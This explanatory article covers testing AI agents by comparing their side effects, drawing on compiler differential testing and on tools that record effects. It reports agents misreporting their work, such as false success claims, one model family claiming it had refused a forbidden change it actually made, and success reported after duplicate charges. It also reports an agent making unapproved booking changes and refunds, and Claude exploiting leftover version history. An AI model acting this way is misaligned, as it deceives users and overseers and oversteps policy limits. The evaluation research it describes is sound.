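# Comparing AI agent runs by their side effects rather than their transcripts

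## What a transcript records and what a run changes

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by operating other software. It can look up a customer, edit a file, refund a payment or send an email. People who build agents often need to compare two attempts at the same task, for example to find out whether a new model or a reworded prompt has changed the agent's behaviour. They can read what the agent wrote, or they can look at its side effects, meaning what it changed in files, databases and services.

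A transcript can show an agent claiming to have made a change that it never made. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a guest asking a travel support agent for a quiet room. The agent collects the booking reference, checks the reservation and tells the guest that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field in the database is still empty. The conversation reads like good service, and the guest discovers at check-in that the request was never recorded.

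### Agents, runs and environments

An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, treats the model and harness together as the thing being tested, so changing the harness changes the agent even if the model stays the same.

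Each action is a tool call, which names a function, such as one that modifies a booking, and gives its arguments, such as the booking reference and the new value. *Aegis* (2025) describes the cycle as a series of steps. In each step, the agent may reason and may call a tool, and the environment returns a response. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from a defined starting state until the agent stops. Anthropic calls this a "trial".

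A transcript is the record of a run's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Many authors call it a trace, a trajectory or a log. A single transcript can be the equivalent of dozens of pages long, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

The environment is everything the agent's tools can reach, and its state is what it holds at a given moment. The state depends on the task. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, the state of a travel task consists of bookings, cancellations and requests to the booking system. A finance task has a ledger and journal entries, and a software task has the files of a code repository, test runs and submitted change requests.

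Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome, which it defines as the final state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may close with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An effect is a change that the run made outside its own transcript. A support ticket that was open before the run and is still open afterwards is part of the outcome but not an effect, because the run did not cause it. An email the agent sent through a tool is an effect, while its chat reply to the user is part of the transcript.

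The net effect of a run is the difference between the environment's state before and after it. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark built on tools such as Slack and Google Calendar, computes this as the records the run inserted, deleted or updated. The net effect excludes anything the agent changed and then changed back.

A complete transcript can miss some of a run's effects. The agent acts only through tool calls, and the transcript holds them all, but it shows only what the tools returned, which can be very little. The instructions in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) warn that a tool may report only "success", leave out fields that it saved, or change other fields without mentioning them. *AGIBenchmark* deliberately builds this gap into its tasks. A hidden condition determines whether a particular operation took effect, and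 the agent has to infer this from what the tools return. Two runs can therefore make the same call and leave different records behind.

### Text, tool calls and effects

Two runs can be compared at three levels: the text the agent wrote, the sequence of tool calls it made, and the effects it left. Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at another. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) scores how similarly two models phrase their replies separately from how similarly they choose and order their tools, because models can match on one and differ on the other. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates actions from outcomes, with one measure for whether repeated runs take similar actions in a similar order and another for whether they succeed or fail alike.

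The quiet-room task shows how runs can differ in their text and tool calls but make the same changes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) prints the transcript of a successful run by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent searched the hotel's policy documents twice before asking for the booking reference. It then looked up the booking, the customer's profile, the customer's support account and any existing tickets. After these lookups, it made its only two changes, adding the request to the booking and marking an open support ticket as solved. Microsoft points out that another agent might read the ticket first, skip the customer profile, or repeat a lookup after a temporary error. That run would have a different transcript and list of calls, but it could leave the booking and the ticket in the same condition.

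Anthropic advises against checking that an agent made particular calls in a particular order. Its engineers found such tests too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers had not thought of. In *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains agents in synthetic environments, for example, lookups that do not depend on each other can come in any order. Its training reward still combines a score for matching a reference sequence with a score for the final database, on the grounds that neither is enough to establish correctness alone. Microsoft also makes an exception for tasks that require or forbid a specific action.

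The opposite case, in which runs with similar transcripts have different effects, is more dangerous. Li and colleagues give the transcript of a run in which a recently promoted employee at a fictional bank asks for write access to an internal application. The agent confirms the employee's role and calls the tool that grants access. The tool returns an error because the employee already has a lower level of access. The agent then writes, "I've updated your access accordingly." But the run created neither the new access record nor the support ticket that the bank's procedure requires. An agent that had removed the old access, granted the new access and opened the ticket could truthfully have written the same sentence.

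Here an attentive reader could have caught the problem, since the error is in the transcript. Li and colleagues measured how often simple checks of the transcript would miss it. They took 121,680 runs by 12 models on simulated business tasks. Of these, 79,853 had failed a check that consisted mainly of comparing the final records with the expected ones. They then asked how many of the failures looked finished:

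- In 84.86% the agent ended with a closing message that asked the user nothing.
- In 80.88% it had also called at least one tool that changes records.
- In 67.24% the last tool result, on top of that, contained no explicit error.

These figures cover only failed runs, but someone watching an agent needs to know how often a run that looks finished has failed. The same figures give a lower bound. The last group contains 53,697 failed runs that looked finished, so even if all 41,827 successful runs looked finished too, failures would make up 56% of all runs that looked finished. Much of that share comes from pooling weak models with strong ones, and a team with a good model should expect a lower figure. The tasks are also synthetic. Still, a closing message and a plausible list of calls are poor evidence that the records are correct.

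Reading transcripts more carefully does not necessarily help much. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment contradicts it. In simulated airline and retail customer service, 45 to 48% of failed runs were false successes, compared with 3% in telecom support, where the simulated user could check the state independently. Advani then gave transcripts to five language models and asked them to tell false successes from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to take confident closing language as a sign of completion. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better, but no model can detect a change from a transcript that does not record it.

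### Grading one run and comparing two

Side effects can show whether a run reached the expected state and whether two runs changed the world in the same way, which are two questions that are easy to confuse.

In most agent benchmarks, somebody writes down in advance what the records should contain after a task, and a program compares each run with that answer key. Microsoft's test environment, ThinkingBox, works this way. The resulting grade leaves out most of what happened. For example, a run that refunds the wrong customer and a run that refunds nobody both fail. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports that two models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, each passed 241 of 507 tasks on all 20 attempts. The two models may still have passed different tasks, and they may have left different records on the tasks they failed.

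Answering the second question requires only two runs from the same starting state and a record of what each one changed. A team can therefore ask it about any task it can run twice, even if nobody has written down a correct result or there is no single correct result. Li and colleagues left tasks with no single correct result out of their benchmark, where each task has exactly one accepted final state.

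However, a comparison of side effects cannot identify the better run. In another transcript from Li and colleagues, an insurance customer asks for more time to pay a bill. She has already had two payment arrangements in twelve months, the most that her customer tier allows. The agent looks this up but grants a third anyway, and every tool call succeeds. A comparison with a run that refused her would show one additional payment extension. Recognizing that extension as a mistake would require a written rule or someone who knows the limit.

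Matching side effects don't prove that two runs are correct. Microsoft asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model changed the room without approval, refunded money and told the traveller that the job was done. Any two of those 15 runs would match on the room change, even though both broke the policy.

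*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) explicitly separates the two questions. It repeats a run several times and reports the share of repeats that reached the same outcome as the original, as a measure of consistency, not correctness. But it relies on a language model that reads only the transcripts, so its evidence about effects is limited to the text and the calls. That evidence is incomplete when a tool doesn't report what it saved.

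### Why a difference is hard to read

Two runs can have different effects even if the new model or prompt did not change how the agent behaves.

The first problem is that the same agent can act differently on the same task, because agents usually produce their text by random sampling. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) investigates three sources of such variation: randomness in the model and the environment, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the plan the agent settles on. In the hotel booking example, if 15 of 20 attempts changed the room and 5 did not, two attempts picked at random would differ on that point 39% of the time, even though the model was the same.

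Environment drift is a change in the services, data, clock or tools around the agent, either between runs or during one. If a hotel has a free room on Monday but none on Tuesday, two identical agents run on those days will leave different bookings. *EnvOS* (2026) deliberately creates drift during a run by having the application show the agent a value and then alter the underlying record, so that the agent is working from stale information. Earlier runs can also contaminate later ones. Anthropic found that in some internal tests its model Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous attempts.

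Even when the intended behaviour is the same and the environment doesn't change, two runs can have different effects that are equally good. In the successful quiet-room run, GPT-5.4 wrote "quiet room" into the booking, while the expected record in Microsoft's account of the task is "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". The longer entry is more helpful, but a hotel clerk could act on either. GPT-5.4 also wrote a paragraph in the support ticket about what it had done, and a second run would be unlikely to produce the same wording. Effects can also differ in substance. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed according to the answer key, although the model had used a loophole in the airline's policy to find a better solution for the customer than the one the key required.

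## How differential testing finds faults without a known right answer

In software testing, an oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether a result is correct. Often it is a list of expected results. *TinyMonOS* (2026), which describes an operating system that a coding agent wrote, calls this an expected-output oracle. To write one, somebody has to know the right answers in advance, and the test covers only what that person thought of.

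The oracle problem is that the right answer is often unknown or takes too much work to find. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, calls evaluating a test's result the "ugliest problem in testing". He tested compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, at the computer maker DIGITAL. He could generate millions of test programs automatically, but a person would have had to work through the same tedious steps as the computer to find out what each should print.

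A benchmark for AI agents comes with an answer key, but *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that a deployed service usually has no complete one. A bad run can also match the key. The paper cites a study of simulated airline customer service in which 8 to 17% of the calls that changed records broke policy, even though the final records matched the key.

In differential testing, a tester gives two or more comparable systems the same input and investigates where their results disagree. The tester can spot a disagreement without knowing the right answer.

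### McKeeman's method

McKeeman needed comparable systems, and compilers for the C language were convenient because several companies had written their own. All of them should accept any C program that follows the language's rules.

McKeeman's generator produced test inputs from a grammar, a set of rules for building C programs out of smaller pieces, with a probability attached to each rule. It chose pieces at random until the program was complete. McKeeman describes seven levels of input quality, starting with random characters. These rarely got past a compiler's first stage, although one compiler crashed because a line was too long. As the levels rose, the programs became grammatical, then used their variables consistently, then compiled and ran. At the top level, they also resembled real programs and printed enough of their results for differences to show.

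Another program ran each test through all the compilers. It kept a test if DIGITAL's compiler crashed or never finished, or if the compiled programs printed different results. It threw away tests on which a rival's compiler crashed, because finding other companies' bugs wasn't the goal. Most tests showed no difference, so people had to look at only a small fraction of them.

A generated program of 500 to 600 lines is too long for a good bug report, so a reducer shortened it. The reducer tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as removing a statement or changing a number to 1, and reran the test after each change. If the failure was still there, it kept the change. Otherwise, it undid it. It stopped when a full round of attempts produced no change it could keep. The result was usually a few lines long and often took 10,000 or more compilations.

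Finally, McKeeman's team went through the reduced tests by hand and discarded duplicates, because random testing keeps finding the same bug until somebody fixes it. Most of the failures can be duplicates. In a comment on the blog post *A Clever Way To Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), an engineer recalls that on the first day of random testing on a chip-design tool, about 1,000 of 10,000 tests failed because of around 20 bugs.

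McKeeman's system found new bugs every day. Most were in the rival compilers, but a significant number were in DIGITAL's own. One compiler treated the condition `if (1.1)` as false, although in C any nonzero number counts as true. Another rejected the valid expression `1 == 1 == 1`. Ten nested pairs of parentheses in one construct produced a false error message, 100 crashed the compiler, and 10,000 brought down the server it shared with other users.

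Developers did not always welcome these reports. A typical reply was "Nobody would do that." McKeeman concluded that the method suits software with few known errors, because a team with a long list of customer complaints can't use a tool that keeps adding to it.

He also describes a use closer to comparing agent versions. When a company replaces an old compiler, its customers may depend on how the old one behaved, including its mistakes. Differential testing then compares the new compiler, as the candidate, with the old one, as the baseline, and flags every result that has changed, whether or not the new result is correct.

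### Csmith and undefined behaviour

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues applied the method on a much larger scale. Over three years, they used their generator, Csmith, to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers classified 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to block a release.

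Csmith builds a program piece by piece. It randomly picks a construct the grammar allows, such as a loop or an assignment, then picks a variable for it or creates a new one. It discards any new piece that fails a safety check. The finished program prints a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its global variables. If the program prints different checksums when compiled with two different compilers, at least one of the compilers has a bug.

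Differential testing of compilers already compares side effects. Yang and colleagues define the meaning of a C program as the sequence of side effects it performs, and the main side effect of a Csmith program is printing the checksum. Two compilers can translate the same program into very different machine instructions that produce the same result, just as two agents can reach the same result through different tool calls.

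The comparison works only if the program has a single meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, which leave a program without any meaning. One example is adding 1 to the largest integer that a variable can hold. Some compilers treat `x + 1` as always greater than `x`, yet compute the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer. Another 52 kinds of behaviour are unspecified, so the compiler may choose among several options, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. The same program can therefore print different numbers when compiled by two correct compilers, and a tester could mistake the difference for a compiler bug.

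Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding such programs. It tracks what each expression might read or change, and rejects combinations whose result would depend on the order of evaluation. It also wraps risky arithmetic in functions that check for overflow. Some choices that the standard leaves to each compiler, such as the size of an integer, are too common to avoid, so Yang and colleagues compare only compilers that make the same choices.

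Shortening a test can reintroduce undefined behaviour. If a reduction tool deletes the line that gives a variable its first value, the program may still produce different results on two compilers, but the C standard now allows them to differ. Yang and colleagues found that the existing reduction tools for C introduced undefined behaviour and left programs that were "small but useless". They had to finish part of the reduction by hand.

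Even when the inputs are valid, a tester should look for a fault in the test before blaming the compiler. *Practical Testing of a C99 Compiler Using Output Comparison* (2006) reports 353 bugs in a compiler for handheld devices, which the author tested mainly by comparison with GCC. Yet it warns that most apparent failures are likely to be faults in the tests, except early in development.

### What agreement proves

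If two compilers disagree on a program with only one meaning, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, both may be right, or both may have the same bug. With three or more compilers, a tester can use a majority vote to guess which one is wrong, but this also fails if most of them share the bug.

How often this happens depends on whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with the others. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those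 of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would have happened about 127 times if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. For example, to check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot 180.

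Differential testing might have caught some of the 1,255 cases, because it misses a shared failure only when the programs produce identical wrong results. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the reference, so two programs could fail on the same input and still produce different outputs.

Yang and colleagues had better results with compilers, never seeing two unrelated ones produce the same wrong result for a Csmith program. Their explanation is that most of the bugs were in the stages that optimize code, where each compiler uses its own internal representation, so its developers face different problems and make different mistakes. The students, by contrast, all had to solve the same geometry problems. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed a mistake that every compiler shared.

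Coding agents behave more like the students. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On 429 of a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The main cause was one geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. Programs by different agents made this mistake, in all three languages.

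Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three failed 131 times. However, the worst groups failed on 419 inputs because their members shared a fault.

### Ambiguous tasks

An ambiguous task for an agent is like an undefined program. If a user asks an agent to move an appointment to early next week, one run may choose Monday and another Tuesday, and neither is wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness for agents as a distribution of acceptable responses, whereas ordinary software often has a single expected output.

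Csmith solved this by generating only programs with one meaning. A team can do something similar by naming the day in the request, but it has no equivalent of Csmith's safety checks for confirming that an English request has only one reading. Careful writing does not guarantee a single reading either. Knight and Leveson had revised their specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and they believed that none of the shared faults came from unclear wording. Four decades later, Ron and colleagues found that the same document allows two ways of measuring an angle. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their answers differ in borderline cases, and some programs failed because they used the wrong one.

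Removing every ambiguous task would leave vague requests untested, and real users make them. If the baseline always chooses Monday and the candidate always chooses Tuesday, the comparison hasn't found a fault, but the team may still want to know that the behaviour changed.

Misleading wording can also make agents agree on the wrong answer. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models attempt each of 50 software bugs five times. All four failed on eight of the bugs in every attempt. Mehta calls such tasks "interpretation traps" because the obvious reading of the bug report points away from the real fix. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 bugs that had short fixes but that none of 19 coding agents solved. The best agents found the right file every time, but on ten of the bugs they misjudged where or how widely to change the code, often fixing the place where the problem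 appeared rather than its cause.

### Errors that models share

Several studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, although mostly on questions with fixed answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies.

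Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% of claims, so a comparison misses a tenth of each model's errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between models' written answers. At that correlation, both models are wrong on 3.25% of claims, and the comparison misses about a third of each model's errors.

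A second model from another company helps only slightly more than one from the same family. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, errors had a correlation of 0.36 in pairs from the same family and 0.26 in pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because it also depends on how often each model is wrong. The second model's accuracy therefore matters at least as much as who made it.

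Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that 5.2% of a set of maths problems defeated every model. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The measured figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but no vote among those models could have produced a correct answer to any of them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models grading the same items provided about as much information as two independent ones.

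These numbers do not apply directly to agents' side effects, because two models that both get a true-or-false question wrong always give the same answer. An agent that refunds the wrong customer could choose any of many, and a comparison would catch two agents that chose different ones. Agents make other mistakes in much the same way. Two agents that forget to save a request leave the same empty field, and the unapproved room changes in Microsoft's hotel example show how strongly agents can be drawn to a single forbidden action.

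The baseline and candidate are often the same model with different prompts, so they probably share more errors than the pairs in these studies. This is a problem when a team is looking for faults, because the comparison will miss any violation that both versions commit. It matters less when the team only wants to know what a new prompt has changed, since a shared mistake is not a change.

### Agents that disagree with themselves

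Csmith relies on compilers being deterministic, meaning that a compiler gives the same result every time for the same program. Agents usually aren't deterministic, because of random sampling, so one disagreement between a baseline run and a candidate run doesn't prove that there is a fault or even a change. Conventional software has a milder form of this problem. Diffy, a tool for comparing versions of a web service, runs the old version twice to see how often its own results differ.

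An agent that agrees with itself may still be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked models the same science and maths questions 50 times and collected 265,000 answers. In one set of results, the model's answers to 77% of the science questions were highly consistent, and 48% of those were wrong. Mehta found the same with coding agents. On 19 of the 50 bugs, GPT-5 submitted a fix on all five attempts, and every fix failed.

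Mehta concludes that the agent was repeating one misreading, because its failed fixes for the same bug resembled each other far more than fixes for different bugs did. That baseline is easy to beat, since any two attempts at the same bug will have something in common. GPT-5's failed fixes scored only 0.27 for textual similarity, where 1 means identical. Comparing the edited files would have shown many differences between attempts that may all have made the same mistake. A tester has to run two fixes to find out whether they behave alike. PatchDiff applies this idea by looking for tests on which two fixes give different results.

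Randomness also makes it harder to reduce a failing test. McKeeman's reducer ran each shortened program once and kept the change if the failure was still there. Suppose an agent makes a wrong refund in half of its runs, and a tester deletes an irrelevant sentence from the task. If the tester runs the shortened task only once, there is a 50% chance that the run will go well and the tester will wrongly conclude that the sentence mattered. Five runs reduce that risk to about 3%, but they cost five times as much, and an agent run is far slower and more expensive than compiling a short program. The tester must also make sure that the shorter task still has one meaning. If the deleted sentence identified which of two bookings to cancel, the agents may still disagree without either being at fault.

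## Recording the effects of a run

A compiled test program can print a single checksum, which is easy to compare, but one agent run may change a booking in a database, save a file and send an email. A tester has to record each of these effects somewhere between the agent and its target. The tester can do this at the tool server, the database, the file system, the operating system or the network, but none of these captures every effect.

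### The ThinkingBox harness

Recording is easiest when a team writes the tools itself, because the tools can then keep their own account of what has changed. Microsoft's ThinkingBox does this. Its tools run on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software. In the quiet-room task, a run has six steps:

1. ThinkingBox loads the initial records, including a booking with no special requests and an open support ticket.
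2. A program called the Session Proxy starts a new process for each tool server that the task needs and passes it the records. The travel tasks need only one server, which handles bookings, support tickets, customer profiles and payments.
3. The agent talks to a second model, which plays the traveller and gives the booking reference only if the agent asks. The agent's tool calls go through the proxy, which forwards them to the server.
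4. When the conversation ends, ThinkingBox calls a reserved tool on each server, `__reserved__geteffects`, which returns the records as the agent left them.
5. A test script checks the records. For this task, it compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole database, with the hash of the expected result. A judge model separately answers one narrow question, which is whether the agent told the traveller that the request depends on availability.
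6. The proxy shuts down the servers, even if the run failed.

The agent never sees the reserved tool in step 4. If it could call that tool, it could check its own work in a way that real booking software might not allow, and the recording would change the agent's behaviour.

A team comparing two runs can replace step 5 with a comparison of the two sets of records. The hashes alone aren't enough, because they show whether two databases differ but not where.

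The records must also be read before anything else changes them. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark that resets its database after a run to replay the reference solution and never restores it. The benchmark's own grade was unaffected because it captured the agent's result before the reset. But a program that read the database later would find the reference solution's records. In one test, an agent that changed nothing and only said goodbye passed the later database check. If a team read the database this late for both runs it was comparing, the runs would always match.

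The main drawback of this approach is the work needed to build the tools. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) cites AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated apps that took 14 months, about 100,000 lines of code and 1,800 unit tests to build. A simulated server also produces only the effects its author thought of. If the real booking system emails the hotel after every change and the simulated one doesn't, the email will be missing from every run.

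### Databases

If the agent works on a real database, the tester can take snapshots before and after the run, as *Agent-Diff* does by copying each table. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, saves the entire database at the end of each run, just before the test environment deletes it, and compares it with the starting state. To check that the method itself added no differences, Khurdi replayed the same actions on separately prepared databases, and only the timestamp columns differed. The snapshots also showed that one model family made a forbidden change while claiming to have refused.

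A snapshot can only show changes in what it covers. In *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, Salesforce's Banerjee gives the example of an agent that refunds the right invoice but also modifies another customer's record, which a snapshot of the invoice alone would miss. Some changes happen outside the tables, so Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, also record user roles, permissions, settings and data retention rules. They script a mistake that creates a new administrator account. On two of the three database systems where they could test this, restoring a backup did not remove the account, and a snapshot of only the company's data would have missed it.

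Before using their recorder, Kaya and colleagues tested it by deliberately damaging each database and checking that the comparison detected the damage. Any team can run the same test, and it is worth doing because a recorder that misses a change makes two different runs look alike.

Snapshots also don't show what caused a change. In one of Kaya and colleagues' runs, the task was only to read data. Every record was gone at the end, although none of the agent's commands could have deleted them. Most likely, the harness restarted a busy database server and it came back empty. Someone who saw only the two snapshots would have blamed the agent.

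Many databases can also keep a change log, a list of writes in the order they happened. Unlike a pair of snapshots, it includes changes that the agent later undid. MySQL keeps this log by default, but in the closely related MariaDB it has to be turned on. A connection with enough privileges can switch the logging off, as Kaya and colleagues' harness did while loading its test data. Change logs don't record reads.

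Frequent recording doesn't have to slow an agent down much, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. After every request, *Planarian* (2026) saves a state it can return to, by taking a snapshot of the agent's workspace and preparing the database commands that would reverse each change. On 50 database tasks, this made the requests take 1.3 times as long but added only 3% to the total time.

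### Files

Coding agents mostly change files. Git, the version control system most programmers use, can list the changes in a project, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) explains why this isn't enough. Git does not track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of agents misusing files, and the harm reached beyond the project in 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks.

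Some file systems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take snapshots of whole directories. A snapshot includes changes made by every program, so if the user edits a file while the agent is working, the snapshot won't distinguish the user's changes from the agent's.

A union file system, such as OverlayFS, puts an empty layer on top of the original files. The agent sees ordinary folders, but everything it changes goes into the top layer, which contains the net changes at the end of the run. The original files stay as they were, so the next run can start from the same state.

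A single OverlayFS layer doesn't preserve the order of the changes or any intermediate state. To keep those, the tester has to add a new layer after each command, and reading an unchanged file then requires searching more and more layers. In *TClone* (2026), such a read took about 1.3 milliseconds with no extra layers and 5.7 with 50. OverlayFS also copies a whole file to rename it.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps a journal. It adds a line to the journal whenever the agent creates, deletes or renames a file or opens one to change it, and by default it takes a snapshot after each command. When reading and writing a large file that had already been changed, YoloFS was within 2% of the speed of an ordinary file system, while OverlayFS was up to 23% slower. The journal doesn't list every write to a file that the agent has already changed, so it can miss intermediate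 versions of the file within a single command.

### System calls

A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or connect to another computer. Every program has to make system calls, so a recorder that logs them also covers any scripts the agent starts.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of what system calls can add to a transcript. In one run, an agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. The transcript contains a single action in which the agent ran a few lines of code to look up titles. The system calls show that this code connected to Crossref, a database of publications, 35 times to look up seven titles. In the second example, which is constructed, the agent runs a script that is supposed to refresh a cache. The transcript shows one command that finished successfully,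 but the system calls show that the script opened the user's private key and then connected to an unknown server.

This kind of recording adds little running time. Bühler and colleagues found no significant difference, and *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured slowdowns of 0.4% to 4.9% on three programming tasks.

System calls, however, contain a lot of detail and little meaning. To keep its log manageable, AgentSpy leaves out most calls that act on a file after a program has opened it. The log can therefore show that two runs both opened `answer.json` for writing, but not that they wrote different answers. If the agent sends a command to a database on another computer, the log shows the connection but not which record changed. A recorder can also miss data that programs exchange. *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks how data moves between programs and files, but does not yet cover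 data passed directly between programs through shared memory or pipes.

### Network requests

When an agent works on somebody else's website, the tester can't copy the database the agent changes but can still record what the agent sends. This traffic is usually encrypted, so the recorder has to run inside the browser or act as a proxy between the agent and the website. *WAREX* (2025) uses a proxy, which decrypts each request before passing it on to the website.

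*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records runs inside the browser. Agents attempted 153 everyday tasks, such as buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs, on 144 live websites. For each task, a person first completed the steps and identified the final request, which would place the order or submit the application. When an agent sends that request, ClawBench saves its contents and blocks it. In a check on human runs of all 153 tasks, it blocked the right request every time and did not interfere with ordinary browsing. A team could compare the saved requests from two runs field by field without buying anything.

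This requires a person to prepare each task. ClawBench also blocks only the final request and lets the rest through to the live site, so Zhang and colleagues left out tasks with several irreversible steps. Because the final request never reaches the site, nobody learns how the site would have responded. For example, it might have rejected the order because the item had sold out.

Recording a request doesn't establish what happened on the website, even if the request arrived. If an agent requests a payment and the connection fails before a reply arrives, neither the agent nor the recorder can determine whether the payment went through.

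### Net effects and effect logs

A pair of snapshots gives the net effect of a run, while a change log or journal gives an effect log, the ordered list of everything the run wrote or sent.

An effect log can be turned into a net effect, but not the other way round. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a folder contains files `x`, `y` and `z`. The agent empties `x`, writes new text into it, deletes `y`, renames `x` to `y`, creates a new folder and moves the original folder into it under a new name. YoloFS replays its journal and reports the net effect: the folder has moved, `x` is gone and `y` has changed. A reader can't tell from this that the agent first wrote the text in `y` to `x`.

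That loss is harmless for many comparisons, but it matters when an intermediate step affects somebody. Suppose an agent refunds $200 to the wrong customer and then reverses the refund. A snapshot taken afterward will show both transactions if the database keeps a row for each one. If the database stores only each customer's balance, the run will look the same as one that never touched the account.

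A sent message is harder to recover. Snapshots of a company's database do not contain an email unless the tool saved a copy, and an agent with access to the mailbox may be able to delete that copy even though the recipient still has the email. To capture messages reliably, the tester has to record each one when the agent sends it.

Khurdi points out that some actions are irreversible even when the agent can reset the data. In one task, a board must approve a change to a company's IT systems. An agent that goes ahead without approval can set the status field back afterwards, but it has still acted without approval.

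Payments show why a comparison also has to count effects. When a payment request times out, the agent can't tell whether the payment failed or went through but the reply was lost. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice. Suppose one run charges a customer $50 once and another charges them $50 twice. A comparison that only lists the kinds of change would list "charged the customer $50" for both runs, and they would appear to match.

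afterstate, a tool for testing services that agents use, deliberately causes such failures. It takes a snapshot, sends a request with a fault such as a timeout followed by a retry, takes another snapshot and checks the difference. In its sample output, a duplicated request for 250 credits adds 500 to a customer's balance, and the ledger has two rows with the same idempotency key. An idempotency key is a label that a client attaches to a request so that the service will carry it out only once, however often it arrives. In this version, afterstate sends the requests itself and can't intercept those of a live agent.

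*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests real agents on six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. A hidden ledger records every effect the services carry out. For each effect a task requires, the grader counts how many times it happened during the run (x) and how many copies remain at the end (ℓ). If a task requires one charge and the agent charges twice and refunds one, x = 2 and ℓ = 1. The final state is correct, but Li counts a duplicate because "a refunded double charge was still charged."

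Across 25,930 runs, how often agents duplicated an action depended heavily on the type of fault. When a service had carried out a request but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the request was delayed, they checked, found nothing and tried again, and then the original request went through as well. This produced duplicates in 56% of runs. Across all models, agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

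Sometimes the counts are not enough, because two runs can differ only in the order of their effects. One agent might charge a customer, refund the charge and charge again, while another charges twice and then refunds one payment. Both make two charges and one refund, and both leave one charge in place. But the second agent's customer has briefly paid twice the amount, which could cause another payment to fail.

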